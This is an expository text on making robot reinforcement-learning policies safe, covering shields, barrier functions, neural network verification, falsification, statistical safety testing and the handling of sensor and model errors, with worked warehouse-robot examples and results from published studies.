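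Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, prove that this can happen even with simple linear motion and one convex obstacle. They also show when such a resting point is stable, meaning that the robot returns to it after a small push. A robot can usually slip past a round pillar if it is slightly off centre, but a long flat wall would hold it in place. They propose an extended quadratic program that avoids resting points on the edge of the safe set. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives simple conditions for choosing the filter's parameters so that the motion behaves well.

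Learning can also help, because a robot that stands still earns little reward. In Li and Belta's channel experiment, the nearest goal was sometimes outside the channel. A controller without learning drove towards it and got stuck at the border, while the trained agent went to the other goal. But agents trained without the barrier tended to get stuck at the border when Li and Belta added it for the evaluation, much like the ship agents whose mask came only after training. Their results also depended noticeably on parameters the user has to tune, such as α and the limits on each part of the command.

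Fawn and Scheutz avoid dead ends with a different kind of barrier. Their program divides the table into a grid and assigns 0 to the goal and 1 to obstacles. Every other cell gets the average of its neighbours, so only the goal can be lower than all the cells around it. The filter requires the robot arm to keep moving to cells with lower values, which takes it towards the goal and away from obstacles. It works with an already trained policy. Fawn and Scheutz demonstrated this in a simulation but reported no success rates. If an obstacle covers the goal, the obstacle takes priority and the arm cannot finish its task. The program also has to recompute the grid when the rules change, which could take longer than a brief rule lasts.

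## How is a trained policy checked against the formula?

A shield or filter corrects unsafe commands one at a time while the robot drives. Before the robot starts work, its designer may also want to know whether the trained policy follows the rule without these corrections and, if not, where it fails. The designer can look for a proof or run tests. A proof can cover the neural network alone or the whole loop of network, motion and obstacles over time.

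### The network and the loop

The rule "if the front range reading is at most 0.2 m, never choose forward" concerns only the network's single pass from sensor readings to action, so a program can check it without a model of how the robot moves. G(d ≥ 0.5) is a claim about the network, the robot and its surroundings together, because the distance at any moment depends on all the earlier actions and on how the robot and its surroundings responded. Engineers call the first check open-loop verification and the second closed-loop verification.

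A network can pass the open-loop check while the robot breaks the distance rule. Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards the pillar at 2 m/s, and its network chooses forward at every reading above 0.2 m and full braking at every reading below. This network passes the check, but the robot needs 1 m to stop, so it is still moving at about 1.8 m/s when it hits the pillar. Conversely, a network that chooses forward at a reading of 0.1 m fails the check, but if it always stops the robot 0.6 m from the pillar, it never gets such a reading and the distance rule holds.

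Mitsch (2024) argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that safety guarantees for autonomous systems are not properties of a network in isolation. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn. For an early prototype, engineers compressed a large rule table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, which became a popular test case for verification. According to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), most of that research dealt with open-loop properties, for example that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop and found collisions, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

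### Bounds for a tiny network

Open-loop verification is easiest to follow on a network with one input, the front range reading d in metres, and two outputs:

forward score = 2 · max(0, d − 0.3)

stop score = 0.4 − d

The robot takes the action with the higher score. The function max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks consist of thousands of these units with weighted sums in between.

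The claim is that stop wins for every d from 0 to 0.2. Trying individual readings can't prove this, since there are infinitely many. Bound propagation pushes the whole range through the network at once:

1. If d is between 0 and 0.2, then d − 0.3 is between −0.3 and −0.1.
2. All these values are negative, so the forward score is 0.
3. The stop score is between 0.2 and 0.4.

The lowest possible stop score is above the highest possible forward score, which proves the claim.

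If the designer widens the range to 0.5 m, the forward score can be from 0 to 0.4 and the stop score from −0.1 to 0.4. Because these ranges overlap, the bounds no longer prove that stop always scores higher, so the verifier searches for a counterexample. It finds one at d = 0.5, where forward scores 0.4 and stop scores −0.1. Forward scores higher at every reading above a third of a metre, so this network would drive the robot across the half-metre line.

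The claim can still be true when the ranges overlap. Suppose the network has a third action, reverse, with the score 0.55 − d. Stop scores 0.4 − d, so reverse scores 0.15 higher at every reading. But as d goes from 0 to 0.2, the reverse score ranges from 0.35 to 0.55 and the stop score from 0.2 to 0.4, so the ranges overlap. Plain bounds lose the information that both scores depend on the same d. Modern verifiers keep it by propagating linear formulas in d. Subtracting 0.4 − d from 0.55 − d leaves 0.15, which proves that reverse scores higher than stop throughout the range.

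A straight line can't exactly match a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, though. For d from 0 to 0.5, the lowest straight line that stays above max(0, d − 0.3) is 0.4d, which is 0.12 too high at d = 0.3. If such errors make the bounds too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases, a technique called branch-and-bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the two usual ways to do this. The verifier can split the range of inputs, or it can treat positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. In the tiny network, the cases are d ≤ 0.3 and d ≥ 0.3. The forward score is a straight line in each, so the bounds become exact.

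Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 64 of them could produce 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 18 quintillion. Good bounds settle most cases early, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

### Using the shield only where the proof fails

A verifier can find unsafe actions that random trials miss. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to steer a simulated particle around obstacles and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one the verifier found inputs that led it to choose an unsafe action. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on all inputs.

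A designer could put a shield in front of such a policy, but in these experiments a shield that checked every action made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long. It changed only 5 to 11% of the actions, so most of the checks were unnecessary. Corsi and colleagues save time by running the shield only for inputs where the proof fails:

1. A program divides the space of inputs into boxes and tests random points in each. It splits a box with unsafe points into smaller ones, down to some minimum size.
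2. A verifier tries to prove that the policy is safe on every input in the boxes where the tests found no problem. If it finds a counterexample, it moves that box to the unsafe list.
3. The program merges neighbouring unsafe boxes, since checking a list of about 60,000 of them at every step would also take time.
4. While the agent runs, the shield switches on only if the current input lies in an unsafe box.

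The verifier needed 1.4–2.3 hours per policy on a computer cluster, but it only has to run once. Afterwards, the shield was active in 29–45% of steps, and episodes took 13–22 times as long as without it. In a second task, where a robot navigates with local sensors, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. The researchers skipped the verifier for that task to save time, so the result relies on random tests and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

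### A small safety module for a large model

Robots increasingly use foundation models, large pretrained networks that process camera images and spoken or written instructions. These models are far too big for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the policy in two. The large model takes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module takes these numbers and simple sensor readings and chooses the action. The safety module has only two layers of 32 units, so a verifier can analyse it.

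The safety properties mention only the sensor readings and must hold for every possible list of numbers from the large model. If the large model misreads the image, the robot may drive to the wrong place, but any certified property still holds.

For an indoor robot, the readings are 11 laser distances spread over the half-circle in front. One property forbids the module from choosing forward if the central readings are at most 0.2 m. Four similar properties forbid driving forward or turning towards an obstacle on either side. For a four-legged robot outdoors, the readings are its position and heading in a square of 16 by 16 m. It must not walk outwards within 2 m of the edge. This rule takes ten properties because walking outwards can mean going forward or backward, depending on the heading. A third task, the playground, has similar boundary properties for a simulated disc.

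These properties describe only the network, but for the indoor robot they come close to implying the distance rule. The robot moves at most 0.063 m per step, so if it detects an obstacle ahead just beyond 0.2 m and drives forward, it is still about 0.14 m away when the property takes effect. This argument holds only if the obstacle is stationary, the readings are correct and the robot stops almost at once. The same property would be useless for the warehouse robot at 2 m/s.

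| Task | Inputs certified | Computing time | Runs with a violation, no shield | Goal reached, no shield | Goal reached, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

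With a shield for the uncertified inputs, none of the four rows had any violations. "Certified" means less here than in the tiny example because the program tests 3,500 random points per box instead of calculating bounds. The target is at most 0.5% unsafe inputs in the certified region, with 99.99% confidence.

The third row has the second-largest certified share but by far the largest loss of success, although the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions. This is a counterexample to Corsi and colleagues' claim that a large certified share is a sign that the shield will rarely disturb the policy. The share counts all inputs equally, but a robot may spend much of its time in the uncertified part. Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss, but it grows with the number of steps. For an episode of 500 steps with 8.8% of inputs uncertified, the limit is at least 44 times the highest possible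 return, which is too high to rule out any possible loss.

They also ran the indoor policy on a real robot for 18 episodes. It reached its goal in 11 of them, with or without the shield. It collided in five episodes without the shield and in none with it.

### Following the loop forward

Closed-loop verification needs a model of motion as well as the network. Set-based reachability, which can check a braking manoeuvre, works here too, but at each step the program must first bound the network's commands over the current set of states. Akinwande and colleagues define the usual goal, a reach-avoid property, which in temporal logic is

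F[0,T] inGoal ∧ G[0,T] ¬unsafe

or "every trajectory reaches the goal within T steps, and none is ever in a forbidden state". For a timed rule, the designer can add the automaton's state to the robot's state, as a shield does.

Exact sets quickly become too complicated. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes sets whose complexity grows with the number of undecided ReLUs, which rises with the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps. Programs therefore use boxes or other simple shapes that contain the exact sets, but the extra space inside these shapes can grow with every step.

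Suppose the warehouse robot could set its speed directly, and its network had learned to drive at v = d − 0.5, so that it slows down as it approaches the pillar. It starts between 1.0 m away, where it drives at 0.5 m/s, and 1.2 m away, where it drives at 0.7 m/s. After 0.1 s, the true distances are between 0.95 and 1.13 m. A program that stores only the ranges of distance and speed has to allow for every combination, the worst being a robot that starts at 1.0 m and drives at 0.7 m/s, so it computes a range from 0.93 to 1.15 m.

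| Step | True distances | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 m | 1.00 to 1.20 m |
| 1 | 0.95 to 1.13 m | 0.93 to 1.15 m |
| 5 | 0.80 to 0.91 m | 0.69 to 1.02 m |
| 9 | 0.69 to 0.77 m | 0.497 to 0.97 m |

The true range shrinks by 10% per step, but the calculated range grows by 10%. After nine steps, the calculated range crosses the half-metre line and the proof fails, although no real trajectory crosses that line. The program can therefore guarantee the rule for only 0.8 s.

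The remedy is to treat several steps as one calculation, an approach called symbolic reachability. Here the next distance is d − 0.1(d − 0.5), or 0.9d + 0.05, and after nine steps it is about 0.387d + 0.306, which gives the true range. For a real network, covering T steps this way means analysing T copies of the network and the motion model in sequence, with T times as many ReLUs. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as its main difficulty. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same trade-off between computation and tightness, and uses the step-by-step calculation, which takes less computation.

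In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle, because the best programs could not yet handle the networks and nonlinear motion of practical autonomous systems. Their method puts the network and the equations of motion into one graph and applies branch-and-bound to both. Mitsch puts the practical limit on closed-loop guarantees at a few seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

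Bak and Tran avoided much of this difficulty by working backwards. They started from every collision state, where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (150 m) apart, and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This made the number of possible inputs finite, so the program could run the networks on each one, however large or complicated the networks were. If the chain of earlier states leads back to a normal starting position, the rounded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found starting positions from which the original system, without rounding, also collides. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

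### Training a policy that a program can verify

A policy may be safe and still be hard to verify, because the bounds on its behaviour are loose. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, make verification part of training. They start with a policy from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method and extend the proof one step at a time:

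1. A program divides the initial states into small boxes and calculates bounds on where the agent can be after k steps, starting with k = 1.
2. If the bounds for some box overlap a forbidden region, training continues with an extra penalty for the overlap. The penalty depends on the calculated bounds, so the policy learns to be safe in a way that the program can verify.
3. The program remembers the boxes that came close to a forbidden region and keeps training on them, because later changes to the policy could make an earlier step unsafe again.
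4. Once the bounds for step k are safe, or after a fixed number of attempts, the program moves on to step k + 1.

Some boxes may still lack a proof at the end. Wu and colleagues sort these by the type of violation and train a separate policy for each group. The robot then picks its policy according to where it starts. In the hardest task, a single policy was provably safe for 74.7% of the boxes, and several policies together covered them all.

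To save time and memory, the program uses the bounds for an earlier step as the initial set for each calculation, instead of starting from the beginning. For lane following with a horizon of 20 steps, this cut the time for a short piece of training from 186 to 25 seconds.

Wu and colleagues compared the result with six other methods. The table gives the longest horizon for which a program could verify every initial state, and the average reward:

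| Task | Verified steps, best other method | Verified steps, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| Drone in space, fixed obstacles | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

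The verified horizons are several times longer, but still short. The drones decide every 0.02 s, so 50 steps are one second and 15 steps are 0.3 s, while an episode lasts ten seconds. For the rest of the episode, the only evidence comes from tests, in which none of ten million sampled starting states led to a violation in any task. The other methods had violations in every task, at rates ranging from under 0.1% of runs to more than half.

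The proofs also apply to a simplified world, in which the motion is known exactly and is described by a small ReLU network with two layers of 6 to 16 units. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safety for a fixed number of steps is clearly weaker than staying in an invariant set forever. But they consider it more practical, because earlier attempts to prove invariance for learned policies had rarely worked beyond simple motion.

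### Joining two proofs

Mitsch proposes a two-step method for guaranteeing safety for unlimited time. A theorem prover first shows, without analyzing the network, that every controller that meets a certain condition keeps the robot safe forever. A network verifier then shows that the trained network meets this condition on all inputs, which doesn't require following the robot through time.

For the warehouse robot, the proof about braking distances already supplies such a condition. At 2 m/s, for example, the robot may accelerate only if it is at least 1.81 m from the pillar, and otherwise it must brake. The verifier then checks the claim that the network chooses full braking at every distance and speed for which the clearance is too small. This is an open-loop claim, like the one about the 0.2 m reading, but it accounts for the speed and the brakes. If it is true for all inputs, G(d ≥ 0.5)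 follows for any robot that starts with enough room.

The clearance contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Mitsch mentions an existing method that extends these verifiers to nonlinear ones. If the network fails verification in some regions, the designer can retrain it there or use a shield, much as in verification-guided shielding.

### Searching for a violation

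If the designer can't prove that the policy satisfies the formula, they can run the policy in a simulator and try to make it violate the formula. This method, called falsification, works for networks of any size and for any STL formula because it needs only the finished trajectories.

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. A better method treats robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the formula, as a quantity to minimise. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf during each simulated trip, and the rule is to stay half a metre away from people while moving. The program tries different moments:

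| Person appears after | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.50 m |
| 3 s | 0.30 m |
| 4 s | 0.12 m |
| 4.5 s | −0.05 m |

The first three runs all satisfy the rule, so a pass or fail result would not help the program choose where to search next. The falling robustness directs the search to later moments, and the fourth run breaks the rule. The designer can replay that run, find out what went wrong and add similar situations to the training.

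A real search varies many things at once, such as starting positions, speeds and the paths of several people. It can get stuck at a run with low but positive robustness and miss a violation elsewhere. As with a robustness reward, the result also depends on how the designer scales metres against metres per second.

### Counting safe runs

Falsification gives no estimate of how often the policy fails, because the program picks the most dangerous runs on purpose. For an estimate, the designer has to draw runs at random and independently. Suppose the policy breaks the rule with probability p per run. The chance of seeing no violation in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, so N safe runs rule out a violation rate of p or more with

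confidence = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For 3,000 runs and p = 0.1%, the confidence is 95%. At the same confidence, other rates need these numbers of runs, all without a violation:

| To show that the violation rate is below | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

If each trip takes a minute, the last row amounts to 208 days of driving. A single violation in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The real indoor robot's 18 safe episodes with its shield are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%, but the robot had five collisions without the shield, which suggests that the shield helped.

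The limit applies only to the distribution from which the designer drew the runs. Suppose the policy hits anyone who steps out from behind a shelf, but someone does so in only one of 10,000 simulated trips. The chance that 3,000 runs contain no such event is 74%, so the policy will probably pass. In a busier warehouse where someone steps out on one in ten trips, the same policy would hit a person on 10% of trips.

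The runs must also be new. If a designer finds a violation, retrains the policy and repeats the same 3,000 runs, finding no violations the second time shows little, since the policy may have adapted to those runs. Choosing among many policies causes a similar problem. If 20 policies each have a true violation rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 runs without a violation is about 64%.

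Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, used this kind of test for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while a moving obstacle crosses its way. The formula is roughly

G(obstacleInFront ∧ predictedDistance ≤ 0.4 → evade)

The predicted distance is the smallest distance between the two within the next second if both keep their direction and speed. "Evade" requires the robot to turn to a prescribed side until it is at right angles to its direct route, and then to keep driving away from that route. A barrier function could prevent the collision, but it couldn't easily enforce this manoeuvre.

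The researchers first tested a hand-written controller while adding small random changes to its commands, up to 0.002 m/s in speed and 0.01 radians per second in turning. They then trained an agent to choose the changes that get the robot to its goal faster. Finally, they tested the trained agent, because the random changes might have missed a dangerous combination and the agent chooses its changes deliberately, often at the edge of the permitted range.

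Each test consisted of 50 runs, and the robot satisfied the formula in all of them. By the equation above, the robot satisfies the formula in at least 95% of runs, with 92.3% confidence. Nine more safe runs would have raised the confidence to 95%. The agent could change little, so it is not surprising that the average score rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

A violation rate of up to 5% would be far too high for a warehouse with people in it, and the rate during encounters could be higher because in some runs the robot had little or no need to evade. If only half of the runs include a real encounter, a 5% violation rate over all runs means that violations occur in 10% of encounters. The calculation works for any number of runs, so a stronger result would mainly take more computing time.

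The study also uses an unusual robustness score, which is −1 for every run that breaks the formula and otherwise measures how well the robot reaches its goal, so it gives no information about near misses. With ordinary robustness, a designer can measure how bad the worst runs are as well as how many fail. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) treats the robustness of an STL formula as a random quantity and estimates an upper limit on its risk from sampled runs. For the warehouse robot, the risk could be the average shortfall in the worst 5% of trips. Two policies that each break the distance rule on 1% of trips would then get different results if one comes 1 cm too close and the other hits the pillar.

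## What happens when the measured distance or the model of motion is wrong?

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards the pillar at 2 m/s, and its sensor measures the distance to the pillar as 1.85 m. The shield allows full acceleration, since 1.81 m is enough. If the pillar is really only 1.60 m away, the shield has calculated correctly from a wrong distance, and the robot comes within 0.29 m of the pillar even if it brakes fully from the next decision on.

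Every hard guarantee on distance or speed depends on assumptions such as these:

- The measured positions and speeds are correct, or their errors stay within a known bound.
- The model of motion includes everything the robot may really do, such as braking badly on a wet floor.
- The robot decides at least as often as the model assumes.
- People, forklifts and other vehicles stay within the behaviour that the model allows, for example below some top speed.

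A proof cannot establish any of these, because they concern the physical robot and its surroundings.

### Keeping extra distance

If distance readings are off by at most 0.1 m, the designer can keep the true distance at 0.5 m or more by requiring a measured distance of at least 0.6 m. Mitsch and colleagues prove that similar margins work for a robot in motion. For errors in position, the designer adds the largest possible error to the required clearance. For errors in speed, the designer calculates the clearance from the measured speed plus the largest possible error. For unreliable brakes, the designer assumes that the robot brakes as weakly as it ever could just after accelerating at full strength, as might happen when a dry floor ends in a wet patch.

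At a measured speed of 2 m/s, the warehouse robot may accelerate fully from these distances:

| What may be wrong | Measured distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.81 m |
| Position, by up to 0.1 m | 1.91 m |
| Speed, by up to 0.1 m/s | 1.93 m |
| Brakes, which may work at half strength | 2.91 m |
| All three | 3.24 m |

Delays also make the measured distance wrong. If a reading is 0.2 s old when a robot moving at 2 m/s uses it, the robot has already driven 0.4 m. It can correct for this if it tracks its own motion, but it has no measurement of how a forklift has moved since the reading. At 1 m/s, the forklift may have come 0.2 m closer.

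The robot must limit its speed to allow for obstacles it cannot see. Suppose a shelf hides everything more than 1.5 m ahead. Under the clearance formula, the robot may accelerate only below about 1.7 m/s if another pillar could be behind the shelf, or below about 0.95 m/s if a person could step out at 1 m/s.

These margins can rule out safe routes. A robot 0.6 m wide needs a gap of 1.6 m between two pillars to stay half a metre from both. If the rule requires a reading of at least 0.6 m on each side, the gap must be 1.8 m when the readings are exact, and 2.0 m when both are 0.1 m too low.

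### Errors beyond the bound

Designers often know the typical error of a sensor better than the largest one. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, 2.3% of readings overstate the distance by more than 0.1 m. At ten readings a second, the proof doesn't hold for about 14 readings a minute. Mitsch and colleagues note that if the error bound holds only with some probability, so does the safety guarantee. Averaging several readings reduces random errors but not a constant offset, such as one from a misaligned sensor.

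An attacker who can alter the readings can choose the size and timing of the errors. The proof still holds if every error is within the bound, because it covers all errors of up to 0.1 m, deliberate or not. Tests with random noise offer less protection, because a policy may pass thousands of noisy runs and still fail on a particular sequence of errors that would almost never occur by chance.

The safety guarantee no longer holds if an attacker alters the distance readings by more than the error bound. If the altered readings always place the pillar a metre too far away, the shield keeps allowing actions until the robot hits the pillar. Larger margins are a poor defence, since the attacker can choose a larger error. A second sensor of a different kind would help more, because the designer can have the robot stop when their readings conflict.

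### Finding the obstacles in camera images

Many shields in research take their positions directly from the simulator, without any error. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, extract them from images instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, they train a neural network to detect the objects that matter for safety. They need only one picture of each object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random places and angles, which produces as many training images as necessary, all with known positions.
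2. A theorem prover shows, in differential dynamic logic, that every controller that meets a certain condition keeps the safety rule. The condition becomes a program that tests single actions.
3. During training, the agent receives the whole image and proposes an action. The detector extracts the positions, and the program tests the action against them.
4. If the action is unsafe, a random safe one replaces it. Hunt and colleagues prefer this to a fixed substitute because the outcome varies more, so the agent will probably learn to avoid unsafe proposals.

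For a robot driving straight towards an obstacle, the condition is the clearance formula for the proposed acceleration, using the measured gap minus an allowance for the detector's error. The detector does not need to detect anything that affects only the reward, because the agent learns about that from the images.

Hunt and colleagues assume that the detector places every relevant object within a fixed distance of its true position. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe state, that it always has a safe action available, and that the models of its motion and control cover what really happens. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent is safe from the first training step. They also prove that a learning algorithm that finds the best policy without the shield finds the best safe policy with the shield.

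They compared their method with ordinary PPO in four simulated environments. The table gives the number of unsafe actions during training and the final reward, as medians of at least four runs:

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded | Reward, PPO | Reward, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
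| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The last environment rewards unsafe behaviour. If the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and leaves new messes, which the agent earns points for cleaning up. The shield prevents this without any change to the reward.

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but their safety guarantee depends heavily on the one about the detector. The theorem is about detected positions. It applies to the real positions only if the detector stays within its error bound, and nobody has proved that it does. The environments were also visually simple, and the detector was trained on pictures of the same objects that the agent later met. Images from a warehouse camera would be harder to interpret because of dust, glare and people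 half hidden by shelves.

Missing an object is worse than misplacing it. The detector reports an object only where it estimates a probability of at least 50%. If it estimates 49% for a person, it leaves the person off the list of objects, and the program tests the robot's actions as if the person weren't there. No error allowance, however large, would help. Hunt and colleagues name the detector's robustness against adversarial inputs as a next step.

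### Comparing predicted and observed motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a method that checks whether the world moves as the model predicts, which the later shield of Hunt and colleagues doesn't do. The method uses a theorem prover to derive two tests from a safety proof. The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows the proposed action. The model monitor compares the states before and after the action and checks whether the change is consistent with the model.

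Suppose the warehouse robot is 2.0 m from the pillar at 2 m/s and brakes fully. The model predicts a distance of 1.81 m and a speed of 1.8 m/s after 0.1 s. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the distance is only 5 mm shorter than predicted, too small a difference for an ordinary sensor to detect, but the speed is 1.9 m/s. The model monitor raises an alarm if the speed reading is accurate enough. If speed readings can be off by 0.1 m/s, the monitor has to allow for a difference of that size. It could still detect the fault by comparing states half a second apart, when the actual speed is 0.5 m/s higher than predicted.

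Even an immediate alarm can come too late to prevent contact. With half its braking power, the robot needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it comes to rest touching the pillar.

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm restricts the agent to actions that pass the controller monitor as long as the model monitor finds no discrepancy. After a discrepancy, the agent may take any action, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. The algorithm drops the restriction because the list of safe actions came from the model, and there is no reason to trust the list if the model is wrong. For a robot on the ground, though, a designer could reasonably make full braking the fixed response to a discrepancy. On the wet floor, full braking is still the best action available, even though the model is wrong about how well it works.

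Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. In a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, which the model didn't allow for. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from about 12,850 starting states:

| Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors, correct model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
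| Ordinary learning, correct model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Monitors, with disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary learning, with disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes, even when the model was slightly wrong. But the protected car lost the car ahead from 96% of starting states, so it was safe mostly because it braked too much. The learning algorithm was simple, and a car trained with a better one might follow more closely.

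In a third experiment, the agent also received a reward for returning to states that the model describes. At a disturbance probability of 50%, crashes fell from 41 to 34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Learning the model of motion

If nobody has a good model in advance, a program can learn one from data. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, present a method called VELM that alternates between learning the model and exploring:

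1. The agent drives with a random policy and records how each action changes the state. It has no shield in this first round.
2. A program searches for a formula that fits the data, built from basic arithmetic, sines and cosines. It then adds an error interval wide enough to contain every recorded change.
3. The agent trains its neural network inside this learned model.
4. The program approximates the network with a much simpler controller, whose commands are a linear function of the state at each time step. It adjusts this controller until reachability analysis proves it safe in the learned model for the whole length of the task.
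5. The agent explores the real environment again. If its action might lead outside the states that the simple controller can reach, the simple controller takes over.
6. If an observed change falls outside the error interval, the program learns a new model.

Wang and Zhu choose formulas for the model because reachability analysis handles them well over many steps. If the model were a neural network, the analysis errors would grow too quickly.

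They prove that if the next state falls outside the error interval with a probability below δ, whatever the state and action, the robot is still safe after t steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.1% and one minute of driving at ten decisions a second, the guaranteed probability is only 55%. To guarantee 99%, δ would have to be below about 0.0017%. To show with 95% confidence that even the average rate is this low, a designer would need roughly 180,000 new, independent observations, all inside the interval. The observations used to set the interval don't count, because the program chose the interval to contain them.

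The experiments went better than this bound suggests. In ten simulated tasks, which included driving around obstacles and keeping to a speed limit, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that uses a neural network as its model. After the unshielded first round, violations were close to zero. The shield replaced 3% of actions in the speed-limit task and between 11% and 26% in the two basic obstacle tasks. A real robot could still hit the pillar in the first round, before it has learned anything.

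Other shields use a model with learned probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields based on the single best estimate of each probability with shields based on a range. Shields that use the best estimates often lead to high rewards, but they do not guarantee safety. For example, if the robot has braked 20 times without a failure, the best estimate of the failure rate is 0%, although the data are compatible with a rate of up to 14%. A range includes these higher rates. With too little data, however, the ranges are so wide that no shield can reach the required probability of safety.

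### Distances with a known error rate

Designers who can't find a firm bound on the error can still measure how often it is large. Conformal prediction turns such measurements into intervals. For a distance sensor, it could work like this:

1. The designer records 99 readings for which the true distance is known.
2. A program sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.08 m.
3. Each new reading becomes a range of 0.08 m either side, so 0.70 m becomes 0.62 to 0.78 m.

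If the new reading comes from the same conditions as the first 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, in which case the range contains the true distance. The method works without assuming how the errors are distributed, so it is suitable for neural networks.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines the idea with a shield for an aeroplane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network outputs a set of possible positions, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for all of them. In the paper's case study, this lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that assumes perfect perception.

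In the small warehouse game, suppose the robot is at speed 1 and the network's output leaves gaps of 3 and 4 both possible. Accelerating is safe only at 4, so the shield allows only braking or holding speed. At speed 2 with possible gaps of 1 and 2, the shield blocks every action, because none is safe at a gap of 1. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest ending autonomous control when it occurs. Requiring 99% instead of 95% gives larger sets of possible gaps, and probably more stuck states.

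A guarantee of 95% per reading is also weak for a robot that takes ten readings a second, since the interval may miss the true distance once every two seconds on average. The misses can cluster in dangerous places. Suppose the intervals miss 1% of the time in open aisles and 41% of the time beside shiny metal racks. If 10% of the designer's recordings come from beside the racks, the average miss rate is 5%, which meets the guarantee. If the trained agent then spends half its time there because the route is shorter, the average rises to 21%, even though the sensor hasn't changed.

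### Shields for a robot that isn't sure where it is

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each state. The rate beside the racks doesn't depend on how often the robot goes there, though it can still change if someone replaces the lamps. Because each rate is estimated from a limited number of recordings, Scarbro and Mangal use a confidence interval for it.

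The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of the true state. It keeps a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. Since the error rates are given as intervals, many beliefs are compatible with the same history. The shield allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under every one of these beliefs.

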